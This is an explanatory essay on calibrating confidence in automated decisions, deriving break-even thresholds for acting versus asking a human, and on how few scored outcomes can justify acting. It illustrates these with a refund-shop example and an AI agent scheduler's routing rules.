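# How confident an automated decision may be without a track record, and when it should be narrowed, tested or passed to a human

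## Calibration, scope and the choice between acting and asking

An automated decision system recommends an action for each case and often attaches a confidence, a number offered as the probability that the recommendation is right. Shops, banks and hospitals use such systems, and each has to decide which recommendations the software may carry out alone and which should go to a person. The question is older than current AI. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. To answer it, an organization needs to know how much harm errors do, how much human review costs, and how well the stated confidence matches results.

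Suppose a shop uses software to decide refund requests. A wrong decision costs the shop $40, whether the software pays a refund that was not due or drives a customer away by refusing one that was. Passing the request to an employee costs $4 in working time. A right decision costs nothing extra.

### Calibration and accuracy

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its results, so that about 80% of the recommendations it gives with 80% confidence turn out right. Accuracy is the share of all recommendations that turn out right, regardless of stated confidence. Three invented systems, each deciding 100 refund requests, show how much the two can differ.

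| System | Stated confidence | Requests | Right | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| B | 97% | 100 | 88 | No, nine points too high |
| C | 96% | 50 | 48 | Yes |
| C | 64% | 50 | 32 | Yes |

System B gets the most requests right, but it is the only one whose confidence is misleading. System A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every request the same confidence, so the shop can't pick out the doubtful ones. System C is no more accurate than System A (80 right out of 100), but the shop can use its confidence to separate requests it can leave to software from those it probably should not.

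Real models show the same gap. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on a set of arithmetic word problems, and it got 82.7% right. They computed its confidence in the same answers in two ways. Confidence based on the probabilities of every word and number in the worked solution differed from actual accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average. Confidence based on the final answer alone differed by 16.9 points.

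### The record and its scope

Calibration can't be judged from a single decision, so it requires a calibration record, which stores past recommendations with their stated confidence and actual outcomes. The record's scope is the kind of case, users, period and conditions to which it applies. If the shop built its record on clothing returns in spring, that record does not cover returns of the electronics it starts selling in autumn.

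Calibration depends on the mix of requests. Among those given 80% confidence, some are nearly certain and others are close to a coin toss, and 80% is the average hit rate across them. If the share of doubtful requests grows, the hit rate drops even if the software hasn't changed.

Ma and colleagues fitted a formula that turns raw confidence into calibrated confidence on one set of maths problems, then applied it unchanged to another. For Llama, a correction fitted on easier problems cut the average error in its confidence on harder ones by 21 points, but a correction fitted on the harder problems raised the error on the easier ones by 19. Moving a correction from one model to another on the same problems could be worse, adding 46 points in one case. So a borrowed record sometimes helps, but one can't tell in advance from the record alone whether it will.

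A borrowed threshold can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one multiple-choice test let the model answer 28.8% of the questions on a second test, compared with 69.5% for a threshold set on the second test itself. When a threshold set on one collection of open-ended questions was used on another, it let the model answer none.

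A missing record should be treated differently from a bad one. A bad record, like System B's, contains outcomes within the scope that show the confidence is wrong, so a shop that knows its software overstates by nine points can subtract nine points. Without a record, the shop doesn't know what correction to make. Hendrickx and colleagues draw a related distinction between "ambiguity rejection", where a model declines because cases of this kind are hard to tell apart, and "novelty rejection", where it declines because the case is unlike its training data. The two distinctions match only loosely, because a case may be familiar to software that has trained on a million similar requests, yet the record is still missing if nobody has scored its confidence on them.

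A long record can also have gaps. *Selective labels* are outcomes that a decision-maker sees only for the cases it accepted. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge granted release. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small worked example in which the decision-maker ends up observing only favourable outcomes, because its own rule screens out everyone else. The refund shop runs the same risk, because if it wrongly refuses a refund and the customer leaves without complaining, no one records the mistake.

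### The break-even threshold

Suppose for now that the confidence is calibrated and that the employee never errs. Write *p* for the probability that the software's recommendation is right. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $40. Asking costs $4. Acting is at least as cheap when

(1 − *p*) × 40 ≤ 4, that is, when *p* ≥ 1 − 4/40 = 0.90.

This is the break-even threshold, the probability of being right at which acting and asking have the same expected cost. In general it equals 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only this threshold minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated and the costs are fixed and known. Chow's rule from 1970 has the same form, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) concludes from it that the decision-maker needs to know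 only which side of the threshold a case lies on. The shop should therefore do the same thing whether a refund recommendation has a 93% or a 99% chance of being right.

Applying the rule to the systems in the table reverses their ranking by accuracy. System A's confidence never reaches 0.90, so the shop reviews all 100 requests and pays $400. System B's confidence always reaches 0.90, so the shop acts on every request and pays $480 for 12 errors. With System C, the shop acts on the 50 confident requests and reviews the other 50, paying $80 for two errors and $200 for the reviews, a total of $280.

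If the two kinds of mistake had different costs, each action would need its own threshold. For example, if a wrongful refusal cost $80 and a wrongful payment cost $40, the software could pay at 0.90 confidence but would need 0.95 to refuse.

If employees get 5% of refund decisions wrong, asking one costs the $4 fee plus 5% of $40, or $6, and the threshold falls to 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. This equals the reviewer's accuracy minus the relative cost of a review, 0.95 − 0.10. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to judge when consulting a paid expert is worthwhile, though the language models tested often depart from it.

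The 95% should be the reviewer's accuracy on the request at hand, not an average across requests. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, when there is no fee for consulting the expert, the best rule compares the model's chance of being right on a particular input with the expert's chance on that same input. If the requests that are hard for the software are also hard for the employees, who get only 80% of them right, the threshold for those requests is 0.70. The shop should then act on many recommendations that it would have sent for review using the 95% figure.

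### Confidence that runs ten points high

If the software overstates its confidence by ten points, it reports 0.90 when the true probability is 0.80. The shop still acts at a reported 0.90, so it unknowingly lowers its real threshold to 0.80. Acting there costs $8 in expected errors, while a perfect review would cost $4. If requests are spread evenly between true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, the shop loses an average of $2 on each one. With the imperfect reviewer, the real threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.75, where acting costs $10 and asking costs $6. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that, in general, a constant bias moves the real threshold by exactly its own size, and expected cost rises with the bias in either direction. Software that understated its confidence by ten points would report 0.90 only when it was certain to be right, and the shop would pay for reviews it did not need.

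Overstated confidence does harm only for requests whose true probability is just below the 0.90 threshold. A request at 0.97 gets acted on with or without the overstatement, and one at 0.60 goes to an employee either way. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the general result that miscalibration does harm only where it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold, and that the harm grows with the distance between the true hit rate and the threshold. In the paper's tests on hate-speech detection, general scores of calibration error were poor guides to how much recalibration would gain. A shop choosing between two systems should compare their calibration near 0.90 before their overall calibration.

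The shop can easily fix a known bias by correcting the reported numbers or by moving the threshold instead, from 0.85 to a reported 0.95 in the case of the imperfect reviewer. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the two fixes are equivalent as long as the true hit rate never falls as stated confidence rises. Both need the same calibration record, because without one the shop can't know that the bias is ten points. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

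### Narrowing, experiment and escalation

Between acting in full and asking every time, the shop can narrow what the software does or run a test before committing further.

Narrowing can mean acting on fewer kinds of case. The shop might let the software decide only clothing returns, or only requests above the threshold. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes several ways to set the limit. A manager can assign penalties to errors and abstentions, as the 0.90 rule does. A manager who has three reviewers and cannot afford a fourth might instead set the share of requests that the software must handle and minimise the errors within it. Another option is to set a tolerable error rate and let the software handle as many requests as that rate allows.

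Each excluded case needs a human review, and the method works only if the confidence or the category separates easy cases from hard ones. When it does, the method can save a great deal of work. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a model that checks wildlife-camera images for animals and passes 1% of them to people. People then review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which takes at most about 3 hours instead of 302. The model's accuracy was 97.8% on the images it kept and 57.7% on those it passed on. System A could not have separated its cases this way, because its figure was 80% for every case.

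Narrowing can also mean taking a smaller or more reversible action in each case. Suppose the shop pays refunds provisionally and can reverse them for two weeks, so that a wrong decision costs $10 instead of $40, but the delay annoys customers, at a cost equivalent to $1 a request. The expected cost of acting provisionally is then 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10 dollars. This equals the $4 cost of a perfect review at *p* = 0.70, so the software can now handle many requests that used to need an employee. Acting provisionally also costs less than acting in full until *p* reaches about 0.97. The shop therefore asks below 0.70, acts provisionally between 0.70 and 0.97, and acts in full above that. These thresholds are right only if someone notices mistakes within two weeks. A mistake that nobody notices in time still costs $40, so the 0.70 threshold would then be too low.

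An experiment is a limited test of how reliable the system or the proposed action is, run before committing further. The cautious form is shadow mode, in which someone records and scores the system's recommendations but nobody carries them out. Because employees decide every request, shadow mode also supplies the outcomes that selective labels leave out. Both shadow mode and a live trial require reviews and cause delay, but in a live trial the system's errors also take effect.

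Testing may cost little. Ma and colleagues found that 50 scored examples improved calibration substantially, and at $4 a review, 50 examples cost $200. A ten-point overstatement loses an average of $2 per affected request, so correcting it would recover the $200 after 100 such requests. However, their examples were maths problems with checkable answers, and the easier problem sets needed more than 50 examples for a stable gain, because a small sample of easy cases contains few confident mistakes to learn from. An experiment needs test cases from the scope where the system will work, and their outcomes must become known in time. It is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision.

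Escalation passes the decision to a human, or to another decision-maker with more authority or ability. The arithmetic above used a $4 cost and a fixed error rate for escalation, which assumes that people decide a handed-over case as well as they would have with no software involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asking 259 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone, 50% when shown the wrong predictions, and 55% when the system withheld its prediction and displayed the message that it "defers to you".

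The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the change in the kind of error was. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments after a deferral, compared with 31% when no AI was present, even though each had confirmed beforehand that a deferral gave no information about the patient. They may still have taken it as a negative finding. The study used survey cases, not a working ward, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown, but an effect in the same direction would lower the threshold. For example, if refund reviewers' accuracy fell from 95% to 88% on requests handed to them, the break-even point would fall from 0.85 to 0.78.

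Review also gets worse as the number of requests grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers facing a fast stream of approval requests tire and come to over-trust the software, until they approve by reflex. An employee who approves whatever the software recommends is no more accurate than the software, so the $4 is wasted. If the shop scores recommendations against employees' verdicts, reflexive approvals also spoil the calibration record, because each one counts as a correct recommendation. Past some volume, the shop may get better decisions by lowering the threshold for action so that employees receive fewer requests.

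### When confidence leaves something out

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that applying the break-even threshold to recalibrated confidence is the best rule among those that use only the confidence. That restriction matters because a calibrated 90% is an average over all the requests that receive 90%. *Beyond calibration* (2022) notes that this average is often mistaken for the true probability for each request.

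Suppose software decides 100 refund requests, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%. Half concern late parcels, where it is right 49 times out of 50, and half concern damaged goods, where it is right 41 times out of 50. Each error costs $40 and a perfect review costs $4 per request, so acting on every request costs $400, and so does reviewing every request. Acting on the late parcels and reviewing the damaged goods costs $240, made up of $40 for one error and $200 for the reviews. Using the confidence alone therefore wastes $160, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that hidden variation of this sort does most harm when the average confidence is close to the threshold for acting without review, as it is here.

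Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such a mixture in a language model's answers about computer security. Among answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the confidence seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had compared several plausible answers, and 90.6% on the other 53 answers. At the refund shop's prices, and with a perfect reviewer, all of these answers would be sent for review. The accuracy of the 53 is just above the 0.90 bar, but that is too few cases to support so small a margin. Calibrating within groups defined by both topic and features of the reasoning cut the squared error of the confidence by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with calibrating by topic alone, but it requires collecting scored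 outcomes for each group.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that calibrated confidence in the top answer is enough only for simple cost structures, and that when costs differ by type of mistake, confidence must be calibrated for each possible answer. A shop that loses $80 on a wrongful refusal and $40 on a wrongful payment should therefore check calibration separately for refusals and payments.

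An employee who has seen a customer's photograph of a broken lamp knows something that the software may not. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider people who combine a model's confidence with their own. They prove that even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, getting the best result can require trusting a "yes" less when both the person and the model grow more confident in it. This can happen because the model's confidence is right only on average over everything employees might believe. Among the requests about which an employee is fairly sure, it can be wrong, and a higher confidence can even mean that "yes" is less likely to be correct. They propose calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's own confidence. That requires a human judgement on every request before the software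 gives its number, so it can improve a review that the shop has already decided to pay for, but it cannot help the shop decide which reviews to skip.

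## How much confidence an empty or short record can support

Bernstein is an open-source scheduler for AI coding agents. According to Bernstein's *Declarative agent orchestration for engineering teams*, the software splits a developer's goal into tasks, hands each task to an agent and checks the output before accepting it. Several models may be able to do a task, so the scheduler needs an estimate of how likely each one is to succeed.

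The scheduler records each finished task as a 1 or a 0 and uses the share of successes as its confidence score. It doesn't use the models' own confidence ratings. Bernstein's *Empirical confidence from outcome history* asserts, without citing evidence, that these ratings are uncorrelated with whether a model is right. With fewer than five outcomes, the scheduler gives no confidence score, and the documentation suggests using 0.5 or some other signal instead.

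When a model has fewer than five recorded outcomes in a role, Bernstein's own model router instead uses success rates that another part of the software has gathered, which also need five observations before they count. If those are missing too, the router assigns the model 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 according to its capability tier.

The only reason the documentation gives for having a minimum is that a single run is too noisy, which supports requiring more than one outcome but doesn't explain why the minimum is five. Bernstein starts reporting the raw success rate on the fifth outcome, so a model with five successes out of five goes from no value to 1.0. A model with a true success rate of 70% has a 17% chance of starting with five straight successes. Among ten such models, there is an 84% chance that at least one will do so, and a ranking by raw success rate would put it first.

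Five outcomes may still be enough for the way Bernstein uses them. In an example log entry in Bernstein's *Model Routing & Escalation*, a cheaper model failed at a task after spending $0.042, and a stronger model then completed it for $0.612. At those prices, if the checks catch every failure and the delay doesn't matter, trying the cheaper model first saves money on average whenever its chance of success is above 0.042/0.612, or about 7%. Five straight successes are ample evidence for that, but poor evidence for the refund shop, which needs a 90% chance of being right before it acts without a review.

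### What a clean record can support

Suppose the refund software has *n* scored decisions and all of them were right. Three standard methods can turn this record into a number.

Laplace's rule starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Software with accuracy *p* has probability *p*ⁿ of getting *n* decisions right in a row, so after such a run the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)*p*ⁿ. The chance that the next decision is right is the average of *p* under that density:

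∫₀¹ *p* (*n* + 1)*p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Learning* recommends adding such "pseudocounts" because raw frequencies give zero probability to possible events that have not happened yet. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) use the rule, in what they call a naive application, to estimate the chance of natural human extinction in the next century. Humanity has gone 100 centuries without a natural extinction, so the rule gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1%.

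The 95% lower bound is the accuracy *p* at which software would have a 5% chance of getting all *n* outcomes right. Solving *p*ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. Software that is right 90% of the time has a 5.2% chance of 28 clean outcomes and a 4.7% chance of 29, so the shop needs 29 clean outcomes before its lower bound reaches 0.90.

The usual formula for error bars can't replace this calculation, because it gives an error of zero whenever every answer is right, however few answers there are (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). In the paper's simulations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from the same uniform prior as Laplace's rule. Used as one-sided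 bounds, the Wilson interval would require 25 clean outcomes from the shop and the Bayesian interval 28, instead of 29. However, software with exactly 90% accuracy has a 7.2% chance of producing 25 clean outcomes in a row, so a shop that wants to keep that risk below 5% still needs 29.

Split conformal prediction produces a set of answers for each case and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, which is called its coverage. For a refund the set might be "pay", "refuse" or both, and the shop could act on a single answer and ask an employee when the set contains both. To build the sets, the shop scores each of its *n* past requests by how badly the software's prediction fitted the right answer, for example as 1 minus the probability the software gave that answer. If a new request comes from the same source as the past ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take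 any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no worse than the worst past score is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), and the shop can guarantee that coverage by including every answer that scores no worse. To guarantee more, it has to include every possible answer, which doesn't help it decide. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit for 95% coverage as 19 past outcomes, below which the set must contain every answer.

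| Right outcomes, no errors | Laplace's rule | 95% lower bound | Highest useful conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.549 | 0.833 |
| 11 | 0.923 | 0.762 | 0.917 |
| 29 | 0.968 | 0.902 | 0.967 |
| 59 | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| 299 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.997 |

The lower bound is much stricter than the other two columns, which pass 0.90 after eight or nine outcomes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that conformal coverage is an average over all the records that might have been collected, so the coverage from any one record can be higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of coverage across records. At the highest useful setting, its mean is *n*/(*n* + 1) and its fifth percentile is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, which equals the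 lower bound. If many shops each collected 29 outcomes, their coverage would average at least 0.967, but up to one in twenty could have coverage below 0.902.

I think the shop should wait for 29 clean outcomes before it starts acting, rather than eight. Eight are enough to minimise expected cost on the next request if the shop believes that all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. I would not put much weight on that belief, because nobody has checked it and the shop is going to use the same software on thousands of requests. Suppose the shop starts after 11 clean outcomes and the true accuracy is 0.76, which is still consistent with the record. Each request then costs $9.60 in expected errors, compared with $4 for a perfect review, so the shop loses $5,600 on every thousand requests. Waiting for another 18 outcomes costs $72 in reviews. The lower bound is therefore a sensible confidence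 cap, meaning the highest confidence the software may act on, even if it reports a higher one.

How long the shop has to wait before acting without review depends on the action. If it pays refunds provisionally, the threshold is 0.70, and nine clean outcomes are enough. If a wrongful refusal costs $80, the threshold for refusals is 0.95, which requires 59 clean outcomes.

Other software projects have chosen different minimums. *Confidence Weighting en Learning Profiles* (2024), a design note for an agent system, weights an agent's record by the number of runs divided by 20, so the record gets full weight at 20 runs. The note says that 20 runs provide statistical confidence, but 20 clean runs give a lower bound of only 0.86. *Promotion gate keys on lower_bound_95 (BCa bootstrap), not mean_score* (2026) is closer to the argument here because its gate uses a 95% lower bound instead of the average,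 on the grounds that ten cases leave the average too uncertain. It computes the bound by bootstrap, drawing repeated samples from the record. If cases are marked only right or wrong and all ten are right, every sample is also perfect, so the bootstrap cannot give a bound below 1.0, although the exact bound is 0.74.

### What the numbers mean for one request

None of these figures is the probability that a particular refund recommendation is right. Laplace's rule gives the probability of a correct recommendation for a request drawn at random from the same mix, assuming a uniform prior. The lower bound describes the software's average accuracy. Software with accuracy below 0.90 would rarely produce 29 clean outcomes, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the accuracy is above 0.90. The shop would need a prior to calculate that probability.

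Conformal coverage is even easier to misread, because sets containing both answers count as successes. Suppose the software gives both answers for 70 requests out of 100 and a single answer for the other 30, and three of those single answers are wrong. Coverage is 97%, but the shop acts only on the single answers, which are right 90% of the time.

All three calculations also leave out the confidence the software attached to each request. If the 29 outcomes include some recommendations given at 0.99 and others at 0.70, the bound of 0.90 applies to the mixture. A shop that wants to act only on the high-confidence recommendations needs 29 clean outcomes from that group to get the same bound.

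The outcomes must also be independent. Bowyer and colleagues discuss tests that ask several questions about one passage of text. If the passage is easy for a model, the model will tend to get all of them right. Refund requests can be clustered in the same way. If 29 requests concern only five faulty products, and the software is either right or wrong about all the requests for a product, the shop has only five independent outcomes, and the bound is 0.55.

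### When the record contains errors

One error makes a large difference to a short record. If 28 of 29 decisions were right, Laplace's rule gives (28 + 1)/(29 + 2), or 0.935, while the lower bound falls from 0.90 to 0.85. That bound is the accuracy at which 29 decisions would have a 5% chance of containing at most one error. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the general form of this test, which finds how many errors a record of a given size may contain. For a bound of 0.90, the shop needs 29 outcomes with no errors, 46 with one or 61 with two.

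With conformal prediction, a confident mistake in the record leaves the guaranteed coverage unchanged but raises the worst past score, so more of the prediction sets contain both answers and the shop has to review more requests.

The shop should expect to need more than 29 outcomes even if the software is good. Software with 95% accuracy has only a 23% chance of getting 29 in a row right, and at 99% accuracy the chance is 75%. Restarting the count after each mistake would ruin the test, because even software with 85% accuracy will eventually get 29 in a row right, after about 740 requests on average. The count can restart if somebody has changed the software, since the old outcomes then belong to a different system, but the old successes must be discarded along with the mistakes.

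A wrong label can inflate the bound as much as a discarded error. If a reviewer approves one bad recommendation by reflex, the shop records 29 successes when it had 28, and it acts on a bound of 0.90 when the correct one is 0.85.

### What to assume before the first outcome

People disagree about how much confidence to start with when there are no recorded outcomes. One option is a vacuous lower bound of zero on accuracy, since an empty record is compatible with any accuracy. This bound needs no assumptions, but a shop that used it as a cap would have to get its first outcomes from shadow mode or test cases, because it would never let the software act live with an empty record.

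Another fallback is the neutral 0.5, which Bernstein suggests. It is hard to tell apart from the 0.5 of a model that has succeeded 500 times in 1,000 attempts, although the two models should be treated differently. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) discusses the general objection that a single probability leaves out the weight of evidence behind it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change addresses this by using confidence in its assessments of uncertainty. Bernstein's simpler remedy is to return the number of outcomes and a flag for insufficient data along with the value.

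It is also unclear whether 0.5 is neutral. Bernstein's routing documentation uses the same number as the starting success rate for a new model but calls it "pessimistic", chosen so that a cheap new model can't be selected on the basis of its first observation. It is pessimistic relative to the router's quality threshold of 0.80. For refunds, it could be much too low or much too high. Suppose 95 of every 100 refund requests are valid and the software's recommendations have no connection to the facts. A recommendation to pay would still be right 95% of the time, and a recommendation to refuse only 5%. The shop could therefore defend paying without any record of the software, but not refusing.

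That example takes its prior from facts about the requests. A prior can also come from comparable systems, and Bernstein's 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 are a rough version of this, since stronger models usually do better. But the documentation doesn't explain where the numbers come from or how many observed outcomes each should count as. A top-tier model can therefore stay at 0.8 through four straight successes and jump to 1.0 on the fifth.

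Two other systems handle the transition differently. For roughly the first ten requests to each model, LiteLLM's *Adaptive Router*, which chooses among language models, relies on tiers that the user declares. It also keeps separate estimates for seven types of request. StudioMeyer's *automl for agent fleets without the vendor bill* describes a ranking that starts every worker at 0.6 and gives that score the weight of five observations. After five perfect results, a worker's score is (0.6 × 5 + 5)/10, or 0.80, and after 20 it is 0.92. The company describes the prior as little more than background noise by then, though it still makes up a fifth of the estimate. Stating the prior's weight is an improvement on Bernstein's method. The scores behind the ranking are less reassuring, because each worker reports all of its own scores and one of them is its confidence in itself.

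The refund shop sends the request to an employee whether it uses 0 or 0.5, because both are below its threshold of 0.90. The choice matters when somebody proposes a prior above the threshold. LiteLLM's documentation includes an example of a model with an estimated quality of 0.95 and zero samples. The shop would need 59 clean outcomes to get a lower bound that high, so anyone proposing such a prior should have to state the evidence for it.

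### Whether good reasons can replace a record

Critch and Krueger illustrate the problem with an investor, Alice, who hears from two advisers. Bob says an investment has a 99% chance of doubling her money, but only 65% of the earlier tips to which he gave a chance above 95% doubled. Charlie also claims 99% but has no record. Alice looks into his reasons, finds he has done almost no market research, and concludes that he is probably badly calibrated.

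Alice discounted Charlie's 99% claim before seeing a single outcome, but she had checked his reasoning first. The example therefore does not show that a 99% claim without a record can be dismissed at once. If Charlie's research had turned out to be excellent, we could not infer from the example what Alice should believe.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to work this out. They argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the chance of a flaw has to go into the final figure. Write *c* for the software's stated confidence, *q* for the chance that the basis for that confidence is flawed, and *f* for the chance that the recommendation is right anyway. The probability that it is right is then

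(1 − *q*)*c* + *qf*.

Suppose the software states 0.99, but there is a 20% chance that its confidence is unfounded, in which case it is right half the time. Its overall chance of being right is then 0.892, and the shop should ask an employee. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the result is 0.941 and the shop can act. Even if the software claimed certainty, the result could be no higher than 1 − *q*(1 − *f*), where *q* is the chance that its confidence is unfounded and *f* is the chance that it is right in that case. When *q* is 0.20 and *f* is 0.50, this limit is 0.90. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so it is slightly too strict to say, as people sometimes do, that a claim can be no surer than the reasoning behind it.

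Ord and colleagues developed the formula for catastrophic risks. In their main example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the report is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, for which one physicist had spoken of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. It concludes that the upper limit on the risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is wrong.

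They note that the correction makes little difference to moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true when the chance of a flaw is around one in a thousand, but the chance is probably much larger for software in a new setting. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a borrowed correction made another model's confidence worse, which is the kind of failure *q* is supposed to cover.

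Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, adds that doubt about an argument should move the estimate back towards whatever one believed before hearing it. Suppose the incumbent's chance of winning an election seemed to be 50% before a model put it near 100%. Doubt about the model then moves the estimate back towards 50%. Doubt about the rules of a lottery hardly changes one ticket's chance of winning, because the chance was tiny to begin with. This is why *f* matters as much as *q*. In the shop where 95% of requests are valid, doubt about a recommendation to pay can lower its 0.99 only to about 0.95, as long as the requests the software recommends paying are no less likely to be valid than the average request.

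A flat cap on confidence, such as Britain's limits on claims for nuclear safety software, ignores these differences. Suppose two refund programs have no records. One checks whether a receipt is less than 30 days old, and the other is a language model that reads complaint letters. There are better reasons to trust the date check, but a cap based only on the number of outcomes treats the two alike. In *Advancing Certainty*, the blogger komponisto objects more generally that doubt about a model is itself a belief and needs reasons. Pointing out that scientists have been wrong before is not enough, because people have since found and corrected many of those mistakes, so past predictions are no longer a fair comparison.

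A commenter replied that people consistently set their confidence ranges too narrow on hard problems, and that in experiments, answers given with 99% confidence were wrong 40% of the time. komponisto agreed that such results should shift physicists' probabilities by some amount, but thought it absurd to let them raise a calculated chance of practically zero to 1%.

I think the objection is right about belief but weaker about permission to act. The shop can believe that the date check is 99.9% reliable and still require 29 clean outcomes before letting it pay refunds, at a cost of $116 in reviews. If the check is as reliable as its designer says, it has a 97% chance of passing. The cap is a bigger problem when outcomes are rare or take years to arrive, or when even a delay causes serious harm. In those cases good reasons should count for something, and the formula above allows for them. Ord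 and colleagues also suggest strengthening them by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first, so that both have to fail before the conclusion loses its support.

### Borrowing from similar scopes

A new scope often resembles older ones, so their records can help predict how it will perform. A method called empirical Bayes, or hierarchical shrinkage, pulls a short record towards the average of comparable ones. *Statistics Day 7* (2017), a set of university course notes, explains the idea with baseball. A new player who gets four hits in his first five attempts shouldn't be expected to hit 0.800, because the best career average among players with at least 500 turns at bat is 0.358.

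Suppose the shop has thousands of scored decisions in each of five product lines and has just started selling electronics. The older lines have an average accuracy *m*, and the spread between them shows how far from *m* a new line might be. A common model treats the lines' accuracies as draws from a beta distribution with mean *m* and variance *m*(1 − *m*)/(*K* + 1), where the older lines' records count as much as *K* outcomes in the new line. After *s* correct decisions out of *n* in electronics, the estimated accuracy there is (*Km* + *s*)/(*K* + *n*). Bowyer and colleagues use the same structure for test questions that come in clusters.

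Here are two invented cases with the same average accuracy, 0.93.

| | Similar lines | Dissimilar lines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the five older lines | 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 |
| Worth in outcomes (*K*) | 64 | 12 |
| Estimate for electronics, no outcomes | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Estimate after 3 right out of 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Estimate after 5 right out of 5 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
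| Level that a new line has a 95% chance of exceeding | about 0.87 | about 0.79 |

Bernstein would report 0.6 after three successes out of five, regardless of the other lines. With shrinkage, the estimate stays above 0.90 if the older lines are similar to one another, because two mistakes in five are then more likely to be bad luck than a sign that electronics is unusual. If the older lines differ widely, the estimate falls to 0.83.

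The last row shows why the shop should not act on electronics immediately, although the estimate alone would allow it in both cases. Even when the lines are similar, there is more than a 5% chance that the new one is below 0.90, and the shop needs about 19 clean outcomes to bring that chance down to 5%. Without borrowed information, it would need 29.

The saving depends on electronics being a line like the others, which the arithmetic can't show. If electronics returns involve fraud that has never turned up in clothing returns, the five older lines are the wrong comparison. Five lines are also a small sample for estimating a spread. In the second case, most of the spread comes from a single weak line, at 0.81, and without that line the shop would have been much too confident.

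Bashari and colleagues propose a method that combines a small set of real outcomes with a large set borrowed from related cases, or from artificial cases generated by another model, and limits the damage if the large set is a poor match. It matches each real score to a similar score in the large set, but only within a range determined by the real score's rank. Coverage is close to the target if the two sets are alike, and stays at or above a floor that the user chooses in advance, such as 80%, even if they are completely different. In experiments with as few as 15 real outcomes, the method gave more informative answers than ordinary conformal prediction. The floor depends only on the real outcomes, so 15 of them can't support a useful floor above 15/16, or about 94%.

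### Seed questions with known answers

The shop can also test the software on questions that the shop already knows the answers to. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a similar method, called the classical model, for combining experts' judgements of quantities that nobody can yet measure. Each expert gives a range for the unknown quantity and for several *seed questions*, whose true values the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. The analyst uses an expert's answers to the seed questions to decide how much weight to give that expert's other answers.

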